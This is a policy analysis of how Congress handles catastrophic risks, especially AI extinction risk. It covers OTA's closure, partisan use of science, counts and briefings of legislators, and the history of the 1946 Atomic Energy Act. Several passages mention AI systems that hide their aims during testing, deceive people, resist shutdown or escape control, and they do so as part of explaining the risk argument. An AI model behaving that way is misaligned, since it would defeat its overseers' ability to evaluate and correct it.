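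Ban and colleagues used the closure of OTA to study a sudden loss of expertise. Between 1990 and 1995, the House committees responsible for energy and commerce and for science had requested 55 OTA reports, while the small business committee had requested one. Compared with the trend in other committees, the share of researchers among the heavy users' witnesses fell after OTA closed by at least 24% of its earlier average of 7.3%, or roughly 2 witnesses in every 100. This suggests that committees could not easily replace OTA, since they would otherwise be expected to invite more outside researchers.

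This is some of the best evidence that internal expertise helps Congress use external expertise. OTA's staff knew which scientists to call and could help a committee choose between them. But Congress also cut committee staff at the same time, which could explain the result if finding a suitable scientist takes more staff work than inviting a lobbyist who is keen to testify. Both committees also had new Republican chairs, who may have wanted to hear from different people. Every other committee also changed from Democratic to Republican control, so this explains the result only if the change mattered more in these two. With only two affected committees, an unrelated event in either could account for much of the difference.

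### Which party cites science

Citations are a slightly better sign than testimony that research has entered the discussion, because a committee can hear from a scientist and ignore what she says. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks, and matched the references in them to a database of scientific papers.

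The share of all these documents that cited at least one paper rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020, which is not what we would expect if fewer staff meant less use of science. Furnas and colleagues suggest that committees with less expertise of their own rely more on outside research. Papers may also have become easier to find online.

Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones. Because committees cover different subjects, Furnas and colleagues also followed committees whose control switched parties. A switch from Republican to Democratic control brought an average of 196 additional citations in the following two-year Congress.

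The parties also cited different papers. Furnas and colleagues calculated how many papers both parties would have cited if party made no difference, keeping each paper's and each party's citation totals unchanged. Under that assumption, if Democrats and Republicans made equal numbers of citations, a paper cited twice would have a 50% chance of being cited by both parties, and a paper cited three times would have a 75% chance. The fairest comparison leaves out papers cited only once, since a single citation can come from only one party.

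| Papers | Cited by both sides | Expected if party made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| All cited papers | 5–6% | 12–13% |
| Cited at least twice in committee documents | 31.1% | 58.7% |
| Cited at least twice by think tanks | 20.5% | 50.6% |

The gap remained when documents had nearly identical titles. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each wrote about the minimum wage, and of the 62 papers they cited between them, they had one in common. The left-leaning think tank mostly cited research on who gains from a higher minimum wage, and the right-leaning one cited research on lost jobs. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) later looked more closely at the papers that both parties use. These papers make up 6.7% of nearly 200,000 cited papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics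 united in science*.

These figures do not show that Republicans decide with less evidence. Committee documents consist largely of hearing transcripts and witness statements, so a citation may come from a witness rather than a member. Members can also learn from regulators, companies and journalists without citing anyone. Furnas and colleagues checked whether Republicans made up the difference by calling more witnesses from outside research, and found no sign that they did. A citation also does not show whether the research changed someone's mind or was used to support a view they already held.

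Differences in trust may explain part of the gap. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96.0% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of Republicans. Complete trust was less common, at 44.1% of Democrats and 9.9% of Republicans. Most Republicans in the survey would therefore consider a scientific report on AI, but far fewer would accept it on the scientists' authority.

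### Experiments on legislators

Experiments can separate the effect of information from the habits of people who already look for it. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails offered expert information, some told a story, and the control emails described the think tank. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which prevented them from choosing whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

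Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. The similarity suggests that legislators' offices respond to more than anecdotes, even on a technical subject. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had engaged with the control email, about 13 would have engaged with the expert email or the story email. An email that stressed ethics drew as much engagement as one that stressed the economy.

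Engagement was greater in more professional legislatures, which tend to have longer sessions, higher pay and more staff. It was also greater in states with less previous experience of AI policy. Both results fit the view that legislators want to learn but need staff to help them. However, Schiff and Schiff could not assign staff or experience at random, so other differences between states may explain the results. Showing interest in an email also takes an office almost no effort, so it is weak evidence that the legislator would vote for an expensive safety programme.

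Adam Zelizer's experiment came closer to a real decision. As he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he randomly gave legislators in a southern state information about actual bills and looked for changes in their positions. The centre presents his work as part of an optimistic account in which good information affects what lawmakers support. But the legislators were considering bills that had already been introduced. Few unlikely catastrophes ever become the subject of a bill, and this kind of experiment cannot show whether information would lead a member to write the first one.

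The Niskanen Center also describes research on legislators who join a new committee mid-term. Colleagues who usually sponsor bills with them begin to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. If members follow well-informed allies in this way, a few who understand AI, like Foster and Obernolte, could influence many others, provided each party has some whom its members trust.

### Too little knowledge, or too little reason to use it?

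Supporters of the capacity explanation can point to the committees that called fewer researchers to testify after OTA closed, and to the state offices that took an interest after receiving information. They can also argue that dangers with no past disasters take more expertise to understand than familiar ones. Any member can understand a flooded town, but judging whether an AI system might hide its aims during testing takes technical knowledge or a trusted adviser who has it.

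The incentive explanation starts from the fact that Congress decides how much expertise it has. It closed OTA, has declined to spend $6 million on a replacement, and cut its committees' staff. Ban, Park and You argue in *Hearings on the Hill* that partisanship and close competition for control of government shape the information that legislators collect. Personal offices in both parties have also moved resources from lawmaking to district work, which makes sense if voters reward constituent services, such as help with passports, more than informed questions about subjects like machine learning.

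Congress did not fund the 2022 request for pandemic preparedness. Every member had just lived through Covid-19, so ignorance of the danger cannot explain this. That supports the incentive explanation, but not conclusively, because members who knew that pandemics kill may still not have known whether particular laboratories and vaccine programmes would be worth the money, and few offices could have checked.

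The two explanations can also both be true. Suppose 20% of the 535 members understand a danger and 10% of those members act on it, so about 11 act. Doubling either share would raise the number to about 21. But if just 1% of informed members acted, informing all of Congress would lead only about five to act. Researchers cannot tell which share is low just from seeing that few members act, so they need cases in which one share changed and the other stayed the same.

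### Did Congress do better while OTA existed?

Congress continued to act on rare catastrophes after OTA closed in 1995. The law on finding smaller asteroids, the money for pandemic flu and the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act all came later. If a lack of expertise were the main obstacle, Congress should have dealt better with technological dangers before 1995 than afterwards, and the record gives little support for this. The record is only weak evidence against OTA, though, because over the same period scientists learned more about these dangers and Congress had more money to spend.

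OTA's work on biological weapons shows both what such an agency can do and the limits of its influence. In a 1993 report on weapons of mass destruction, OTA warned that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington in the right weather could kill up to three million people. Congress closed OTA in 1995. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people, and members of Congress cited the report at a hearing that November.

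The report was useful when members wanted it, and preparing a good one in the weeks after the attack would have been very difficult. But its warning alone had not made biological terrorism a priority. Congress did pass a law in 1996 to train local emergency workers for attacks with such weapons, after a religious group released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Tokyo attack looks like a focusing event. Expertise may help most after such an event, when members are ready to act and need a sound account of the danger.

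Acid rain, which OTA studied in the 1980s, is a more favourable example for the agency. In 1990 Congress passed controls on the pollution that causes it, but only after about a decade of argument between regions that burned coal and regions that suffered the damage. OTA may have improved the law or brought it forward, but we can't observe what Congress would have done without it.

### What would settle the question

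Researchers could compare countries. Britain's Parliament has had its own science office since 1989 and Germany's since 1990, and both offices stayed open after OTA closed. A study could test whether these legislatures have since paid more attention to technological dangers than Congress has. But they also differ from Congress in their electoral systems and party discipline, and much more of their legislation comes from the government.

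Assigning AI specialists to congressional offices by lottery would provide more convincing evidence. An office that takes on a specialist has usually shown an interest in AI already, so its later activity is weak evidence of the specialist's effect. Fellowships would be a natural place to try a lottery, since sponsors could assign fellows at random if more offices wanted them than could have one. Researchers could then compare the offices over several years, looking at actions that required some political sacrifice from their members, such as pressing for money in a spending bill or voting against the party's leaders. A large difference would support the capacity explanation. If the offices with specialists asked better questions at hearings but acted no differently, incentives would be the more likely obstacle.

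If the proposed Congressional Office of Technology opened, members' requests to it would also help show whether a lack of expertise keeps them from considering unlikely catastrophes. Any member could ask it for help at no cost and get an answer within two weeks. If members asked about dangers that were not yet in the news, a lack of expertise would probably have been holding them back. If nearly all their requests concerned bills already close to a vote, Congress would have gained expertise but no greater interest in unlikely catastrophes.

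## How many legislators understand the argument that AI could cause extinction?

Published estimates suggest that in early 2026 about 10 to 50 of the 535 members of Congress could explain the argument that AI could cause extinction, and many more had probably heard of it. These estimates rely on members' public statements and the impressions of campaigners who have met politicians or their staff, because no representative survey of Congress on the subject appears to exist. The number of members who know about the risk helps show whether Congress neglects it through ignorance or through lack of incentives.

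### What pollsters have asked

Pollsters reach Congress mostly through its staff. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), a survey of 85 senior aides about the year ahead, 70% thought Congress was unlikely to override state AI rules in 2026. By the next spring, 11% of aides expected a federal AI framework to pass before the end of the Congress, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Both results are forecasts about legislation, which an aide could make without ever having heard of superintelligence.

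Another poll of aides, Capitol Pulse, asked who should regulate AI. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reported that 57% wanted a mixture of federal and state rules. HillFaith also reported that, in a separate round, 86% wanted the government rather than private industry to take the lead. Aides might want rules because of extinction, job losses or forged videos, and the poll answers don't separate these reasons.

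Schiff (2025) used survey answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states to study how AI policy becomes partisan. Researchers have also tracked local officials' attitudes to AI policy. In Britain, YouGov polled members of Parliament (MPs) in 2023. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reported that 44% were optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. The MPs were judging their own understanding of a very broad subject, and some of the 23% may have been thinking only of jobs and privacy.

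### Four things that estimates confuse

People who say that a politician "understands" the extinction-risk argument can mean at least four things.

| What they may mean | What would show it |
|---|---|
| She has heard of it | She recognises the claim when an interviewer describes it |
| She can state it | She explains in her own words why developers might lose control of superintelligence and why people might die |
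| She believes it | She gives the danger a substantial probability when nobody will publish her answer |
| She says so in public | She makes a speech or signs a statement |

A legislator can understand the argument, believe its conclusion or state that conclusion in public without doing the other two. A sceptic may be able to state every step and reject the conclusion. A member who trusts Geoffrey Hinton may believe that AI could kill everyone without being able to say why, and another may make that claim in public because the subject is in the news that week.

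Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 members of Congress have heard of the argument, 50 can state it, 40 believe it and 15 have said publicly that they do. A journalist could then truthfully report that 75%, 9%, 7% or 3% of Congress "gets" the danger, depending on which group was counted. Of these four measures, being able to state the argument is the closest to understanding it, but most of the evidence is about the other three.

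### A count of what members have said

The main American estimate comes from *What Washington Says About AGI*, an online post from around the start of 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The post used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a cost of a few hundred dollars, to search the web for public statements about AI by every member of Congress. GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a danger to humanity, and how far competition with China dominated their views.

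The post concludes that roughly 20 members take AGI seriously, and it names 21. For 151 members, the search found no substantial quotation about AI. The post's short descriptions of the 21 fall into three groups.

| How the post describes them | Members | Republicans among them |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about safety | 10 | 2 |
| Mostly, somewhat or possibly worried | 4 | 2 |
| Not clearly worried, and mainly concerned with beating China | 7 | 6 |

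The 21 members who took AGI seriously were ten Republicans, ten Democrats and one independent, but they disagreed about its implications. A member who expects AGI soon and fears that China will build it first has reason to want American companies to hurry, which is nearly the opposite of what most people who accept the extinction-risk argument want. The figure of 20 therefore overstates how many members publicly accept that argument. The number on the list who did was closer to 10, or 14 with the doubtful cases.

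The percentages depend on what one assumes about the 151 silent members.

1. If none of them takes AGI seriously, the share is 20 out of 535, or 3.7%.
2. If they resemble the members who have spoken, it is fair to leave them out. The share is then 20 out of 384, or 5.2%.
3. If all of them take AGI seriously and have never mentioned it, the share is 171 out of 535, or 32%.

The third assumption is far-fetched, because politicians who care about a subject usually talk about it. For the same reason, the true figure is probably closer to 3.7% than to 5.2%. For the ten members the post describes as worried about safety, the first two calculations give 1.9% and 2.6%.

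### How reliable is the scoring?

A language model may give a different score each time it is asked. The author reduced this problem by averaging the scores GPT-4o might have given, weighted by how likely it was to give each one. But the average can hide large differences between those scores. If GPT-4o was equally likely to give a member 90 or 30, she would get 60, which fits neither reading of what she said.

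Small errors matter a great deal when the group being counted is small. Suppose that 20 of the 384 members with statements take AGI seriously. A scorer that missed four of them and wrongly included 3% of the other 364 would list 27 names, 11 of them wrong. The author checked every quotation in the post and spot-checked the scores, finding them noisy but reasonable. Checking the quotations of listed members helps catch wrong inclusions but does not find members whom the search or the scorer missed. A reader suggested adding a second search for missing statements and a search of posts on the social network X.

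The scores seem to reflect knowledge in a few cases. Three of the members with the strongest safety views have some technical training. Bill Foster used neural networks, the technology behind current AI, in particle physics in the 1990s. Ted Lieu studied computer science and has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Don Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75, and has complained about people in the industry who tell him AGI is far off or that somebody can always unplug it.

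### Why silence is not ignorance

The 21 do not include Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, or Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate forums of 2023, one of which had "Doomsday Scenarios" in its title. Both men had certainly heard the extinction-risk argument, and Obernolte could very probably state it. The post set out to measure what members say, so omitting them was not a mistake, but 3.7% is not the share of Congress that knows about the danger.

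Members have ordinary reasons to keep quiet about the argument. Someone who has heard it and thinks it absurd gains nothing by saying so. Someone who half believes it may worry about sounding like a crank, and a member who sits on the agriculture committee may never have had reason to raise it.

Public statements can also exaggerate what a member knows, since staff write many of them. One reader of the post, who had recently begun working in politics, warned that a politician can say she is concerned about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The post does not cover votes, so it cannot show whether members do this.

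### Briefings in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has met more legislators about extinction from AI than any other group that has published its results. Its early findings are in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), by a policy adviser who briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

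She judged that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had done little more than use a chatbot occasionally for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. The figure describes familiarity with AI in general, not the share who had never heard that AI might cause extinction. It is also one person's impression from conversations in which she did not ask everyone the same questions.

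Some of her anecdotes are more informative than the percentage. One parliamentarian told her team that if a company were developing an AI system with unacceptable risks, the board would stop it. The parliamentarian had not considered why companies in a race might deploy a dangerous system anyway. Other people she met assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against anyone. They had missed that a system could hide its aims simply because doing so would help it achieve them. She had just described the danger to all of these people, but they could not yet have stated the argument.

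The sample could mislead in either direction. García Martínez began with parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI, which would make the group better informed than Parliament as a whole. She then wrote to many others without an introduction, and those who knew little may have been more likely to accept a 45-minute briefing than colleagues who already understood the subject. ControlAI also has an interest in finding that legislators know little, because its briefings are meant to inform them and it asks donors to fund more. That interest is a reason to treat her figure with caution, though it is not evidence that the figure is wrong.

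ControlAI has since doubled the number of briefings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 first meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and staff alone attended the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample and members of the Lords 35%. She gives no new figure for familiarity, so the 80–85% still describes people she met before the summer of 2025. She reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown. Someone who doesn't know this will struggle with the second and third steps of the extinction-risk argument.

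### What does a signature show?

ControlAI asks the politicians it briefs to sign a statement. In her first report, García Martínez said that one in three had done so. A year later, Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, claimed about one in two. The most exact figure, 48.5%, comes from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author that excludes politicians who already supported the campaign before their meeting and those who signed without one.

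This estimate is only partly independent of ControlAI. The two people who made it belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied much of their data and commented on their draft. They disclose all of this, but nobody independent appears to have checked the count.

If one in three politicians signed the statement over the first 70 briefings and 48.5% over all 140, then nearly two-thirds must have signed in the later 70, unless some from the first group signed afterwards. The briefings may have improved, and a statement with dozens of signatures is easier to sign than one with three. Supporters had also begun introducing their colleagues, who were probably more sympathetic than strangers chosen from a list.

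Sixteen politicians had signed by February 2025, according to BGR, and more than 100 by that December, according to The Epoch Times. lgonza counted 125 on 5 May 2026, and Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 125" at the end of July. García Martínez describes support as spreading faster and faster once the campaign had 40 or 50 names. But the campaign gained signatures more slowly in 2026, at about five a month from December 2025 to May 2026, compared with about eight a month from February to December 2025. She also has speeches and parliamentary questions in mind, and may still be right about those.

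ControlAI wrote to all British politicians, but its 48.5% sign-up rate counts only those who agreed to a meeting, so it does not show that half of all British politicians would sign. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two chambers. About 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons.

A signature is weaker evidence of belief than it may seem, because a politician could agree with every sentence of the statement and still think extinction very unlikely. The statement begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. It then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation. Signing a statement that mentioned extinction still carried some risk. Staff and MPs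 who saw it early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

A signature is even weaker evidence that someone can state the argument. García Martínez advises other campaigners to open with the list of famous people who have signed the 2023 statement on extinction, because the claim is more credible from them than from her. She also recommends leaving out most technical detail so that politicians remember the message. This is sensible advice for winning support, and she does want politicians to be able to explain their position in their own words. But a politician could sign because Hinton is worried, without yet knowing the argument.

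Some signatories had no briefing. If 48.5% of about 150 meetings led to a signature, roughly 73 of the 125 signatories signed after a briefing and about 50 signed some other way. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. The rest of those 50 may have known the argument well or hardly at all.

The sign-up rate is better evidence of whether politicians resist the argument once somebody explains it than of how many understand it. Many evidently do not resist it, which gives some support to the view that legislators neglect such dangers because they lack information. But signing a statement is easy. In March 2026, one of ControlAI's supporters proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, about a quarter of the number who had signed the statement, although some of the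 others may not have been asked.

### Reports from Washington

The American evidence starts in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when Fox News asked members of Congress to rate their own knowledge of AI out of ten (*AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem*). Senator Cynthia Lummis gave herself 1.5. Lieu and Don Bacon each said five, Mark Takano five or six, and Nancy Mace eight or nine.

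These ratings measure confidence at least as much as knowledge. Lieu, the computer science graduate, gave himself a much lower rating than Mace gave herself, yet the later count of public statements lists her as concerned only about losing the AI race to China. She may know the extinction-risk argument and reject it, but we can't tell from her score out of ten. Fox News did not interview a random sample of members, and none of the ratings concerned extinction.

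*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, discusses the 50 to 70 meetings Orpheus held with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the statement on extinction. Orpheus expected staffers to laugh at the idea that AI could cause extinction, but most had no strong view. Some said they could easily see how AI might threaten global security, and a few were already worried. Only about four staffers, or 6–8% of the number of meetings, both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation.

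Many of the others seemed genuinely concerned but did not plan to act or expect their member to. They were glad that somebody else was working on the problem. Orpheus also says that loss of control and superintelligence were rarely the main subject of these meetings, so many aides may have left knowing that serious people feared extinction without having heard how AI could cause it.

Two years later, Jason Green-Lowe described a similar lack of knowledge. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws and had held 406 congressional meetings in just under two years. He was startled by how many staff "had simply never heard" that AI could pose catastrophic risks, or had never heard the arguments explained calmly and simply. He did not say how many were in each group, and he was writing an appeal for donations when his organisation was within weeks of closing.

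Green-Lowe says that his team met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. His total works out to 50 to 60 meetings a quarter, enough for about a tenth of the members' personal offices. His team may well have known the offices that led on AI, but its impressions are weaker evidence about the other nine-tenths.

In February 2025, an advocate quoted by García Martínez met a representative who did not know that people cannot simply read how a language model works. This is one anecdote about one member, but the gap matters because someone who thinks engineers can look inside a model and see its aims has little reason to expect them to lose control of it.

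ControlAI began working in Washington in mid-2025 and says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff. Most were staff. lgonza reports that by May 2026 the group had met 18 members, or 3.4% of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices. ControlAI has not published a sign-up rate for the United States. Its British rate is a poor substitute because British politicians signed a general call for regulation that their government had already promised, while the group asks American politicians to support a worldwide ban.

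### Where the range of 10 to 50 comes from

The low end of the range is ten, the number of members who are classed as worried about safety in the count of public statements. A few of them may not be able to explain why they are worried, but other members, such as Obernolte, understand AI well and are not among the ten, so the true figure is unlikely to be much below ten.

For a high estimate, suppose that all 21 members on the list and all 18 whom ControlAI had briefed could state the argument. That makes 39 if no member belongs to both groups. Adding about ten for members who learned it through technical training, committee work or the 2023 forums brings the total to roughly 50, or 9% of Congress. Both assumptions are generous, since a member may not remember the steps of an argument months after a single meeting. The ten is a guess, and private conversations leave no record, so the real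 number could be higher.

The other three kinds of understanding are harder to estimate or give very different answers.

- Most members had probably heard the bare claim that AI might wipe out humanity, since the 2023 statement was widely reported and the Senate had held a forum on the subject. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, told The Epoch Times in December 2025 that most lawmakers "still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers". He was speaking of lawmakers in general, and someone can know the claim without knowing the word.
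- Nobody has good evidence of how many members believed it.
- Between 10 and 14 had said in public that they were worried, and perhaps a few more whom the search missed.

### How September 2026 outdated the estimates

All of these figures predate Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Within three days of his warning, dozens of members called for action on AI, several times the number who had expressed worry at the start of the year. Descriptions of individual members can also go out of date quickly. The earlier count listed Chris Murphy as only somewhat worried about safety and more interested in jobs and spiritual life, but in September he said that AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

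LaCasse (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reported that Coxon's resignation was a major reason Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and Senate Majority Leader John Thune were working on a safety bill. None of the three was among the 21. By then nearly every member must have heard the claim that AI could kill everyone, if only because reporters were asking about it.

Whether more members could state the argument is much less certain. News reports focused on who was frightened and how likely they thought extinction was, and a member could learn both without learning how an AI system might escape control. Some coverage also gave members a reason not to look further. Axios reported that many people took Evan Hubinger's remarks as either a public relations blunder or marketing for Anthropic, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

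For Congress after September, the estimate of how many members have heard the argument should therefore rise to almost all, and the estimate of how many have spoken about it in public to at least a few dozen. The range of 10 to 50 for stating the argument is probably too low by now, but there is no evidence for calculating a new one.

### A survey that would settle the matter

A good survey would ask about each kind of understanding separately, in an order that keeps one question from giving away the answer to the next.

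1. Invite all 535 members to take part in confidence. Where a member refuses, interview the aide who handles AI, and report the aides' answers separately.
2. Before mentioning extinction, ask what is the worst harm that AI could do. This shows who already has the danger in mind.
3. Read out several arguments about AI and ask which ones the member has heard before. One should be an argument that the researchers have made up. If a fifth of members claim to recognise it, a good many of those who claim to recognise the real one are probably bluffing too.
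4. Ask the member to explain in her own words why some researchers think AI could cause extinction. Two people, one of them a sceptic about the danger, should mark the answers against the steps of the argument without knowing who gave them.
5. Ask how likely she thinks it is, and compare her answer with what she has said in public.

If 150 members chosen at random took part and 5% could state the argument, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. Refusals are a bigger worry than sampling error. If 10% of the 150 who answered could state the argument, but only 2% of the 385 who refused could, the survey result would be 10% when the true figure was about 4%. Researchers could look for this problem by checking whether members who had already spoken about AI were more likely to take part.

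Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025) shows that its poll of senior aides ran five times that year, so the poll could include a few questions about the extinction argument and repeat them. Officials will also answer direct questions about losing control of AI. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* presents a survey of 111 national security specialists, carried out in 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of them expected systems resembling AGI within a few years. They were not legislators, so their answers cannot substitute for answers from Congress.

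ControlAI could use the same questions to test what offices learn from its briefings. It could randomly select half of the offices that agree to a meeting and brief them immediately, brief the rest three months later, and have an independent pollster question both groups just before the second round. If the briefed offices recognised the argument more often than the others but explained it no better, the briefings would be raising awareness without adding much understanding.

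## How did nuclear danger enter debate in Congress, and does the comparison with AI hold?

When Congress funded the atomic bomb in 1944, only seven or eight of its 531 members knew what they were paying for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the congressional reporter Catie Edmondson. That is about 1.5%, a smaller share than the 2–9% who could probably explain the argument for extinction risk from AI in early 2026. The public learned of the bomb on 6 August 1945, and within a year Congress had passed a law to control atomic energy. Many people who want rules for AI look to this history for a model.

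### Paying for a secret

The Roosevelt administration first paid for the Manhattan Project, the secret Army programme that built the atomic bomb, by diverting money Congress had given the Army for other purposes. By 1944 officials feared that Germany was ahead and that the diverted money would not be enough. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, privately asked the leaders of each chamber for $800 million, roughly $12 billion in today's money. The leaders hid the money in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody had asked about it.

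The leaders could not judge the science. Speaker Sam Rayburn had not heard of Bush before their meeting, and Senator Elmer Thomas wrote that he had never come across the word "fission". The House leaders were more impressed that General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had come to ask for the money himself.

Other members could see that something very large was going on. The project employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion, and constituents were telling their representatives about waste and expensive housing. On 25 February 1945, Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress (Patterson 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). Two weeks earlier he had asked a House subcommittee to let him move more money to the project. He told its members the total spent so far but refused to answer several other questions,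 and they did not object.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who investigated military waste, was harder to satisfy. He told Patterson he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he expected to satisfy Engel "for the time being". The War Department also refused to let a committee on wartime waste, led by then-senator Harry Truman, visit the project's plant in Washington state. By the time Engel and a few colleagues saw the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Truman was president and had to approve their trip.

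Engel and Truman asked whether the Army was wasting money, but they did not know about the weapon and so could not ask whether the world would be safer without it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* counts this secrecy as an advantage for the project's managers, who could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Aftergood (2014) observes that telling Congress as little as possible became part of the template for later secret programmes. The episode shows that Congress will spend heavily on an uncertain technical project, at least in wartime and when people it trusts vouch for the project. It is not evidence that Congress would fund efforts to prevent a danger, since the money went towards creating one.

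### From Hiroshima to the Atomic Energy Act

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, later gave senators Japanese estimates of the dead and missing from the atomic bombings: 70,000 to 120,000 in Hiroshima and 40,000 to 45,000 in Nagasaki. The bombings were an unusually clear focusing event for Congress. Before the end of 1945, Representative Louis Ludlow had introduced a resolution urging the United Nations to ban the atomic bomb as an instrument of war (Congressional Record, 1945). But most of the argument in Congress was about who should control atomic energy at home.

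Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the administration's draft law on 3 October, eight weeks after Hiroshima. The May–Johnson bill would have put all atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians, and punished breaches of its secrecy rules with up to ten years in prison. Truman wanted Congress to pass it quickly. May sent it to the committee he chaired, Military Affairs, which began hearings on 9 October, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

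Many of the scientists who had built the bomb were appalled by the bill, though the most famous, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer, thought it acceptable, according to Atomic Archive. Researchers in Chicago and Oak Ridge organised against it, and by the end of October the project's four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week (Garisto, 2021, *December 1945*). TIME's *The Guilty Men* described May's committee as "flooded with scientists' protests". Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November.

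Alice Kimball Smith's *A peril and a hope* (1965), the standard history of this campaign, gives the scientists' main warnings: no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, there was no effective defence against it, and an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. Many physicists also thought that the secrecy rules in the May–Johnson bill threatened their whole discipline, so they had a concentrated interest in defeating the bill. Such an interest often helps a group win in Congress.

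Their ally in the Senate was Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, who persuaded his colleagues to create a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. The physicist Edward Condon, its scientific adviser, gave the senators private lessons in nuclear physics and sat with them at public hearings. The committee met almost daily for five months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

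A transcript from the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) shows how senators with some technical help could question a witness about radiation. On 28 November, Groves told them that the bombs had left no lasting radioactivity in the two Japanese cities. He called this "a very positive 'none'" and added that doctors described death from radiation as "a very pleasant way to die". McMahon asked about the New Mexico test, in which the bomb had exploded on top of a tower. Groves conceded that the ground there had become radioactive and that he would not have wanted to live on it. Senator Eugene Millikin then asked what would have happened if the Japanese bombs had exploded at ground level. Groves said that they would have caused a considerable number of radiation casualties and left an area closed to traffic, with effects lasting for months.

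Within a few minutes, the senators established that the reassuring answer depended on the height of the explosion. They might have asked the same questions after reading a newspaper, so we can't credit Condon's lessons alone. But few members of May's committee had questioned Groves so closely in October, during the very brief hearings on the administration's bill.

McMahon's own bill, introduced on 20 December, put atomic energy under civilian control and supported the spread of scientific information. Groves opposed it because he thought its security was weak and the military's role too small (Atomic Archive). In *Letter to Senator McMahon*, Truman asked for a law with "utmost speed". In February 1946 news of a spy ring strengthened the supporters of secrecy, and the committee tightened the bill. The Senate passed it on 1 June and the House on 20 July, by 265 votes to 79. Truman signed the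 Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, 360 days after Hiroshima. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five civilian members.

The scientists won the argument over civilian control but had much less success in reducing the danger they had described as the end of civilisation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept severe secrecy rules, and the American plan for international control failed at the United Nations the same year. Congress could settle the domestic question by itself, but international control needed Soviet agreement. Citing 1946 as a success for catastrophic-risk policy is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which result they mean.

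Some members of Congress also came to treat their expert advisers as opponents. On 1 March 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities began publicly attacking Condon's loyalty. Wang (2001), in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, calls this the most public political attack on a scientist in the Cold War up to then. The Office of Technology Assessment later lost Republican support over missile defence.

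### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

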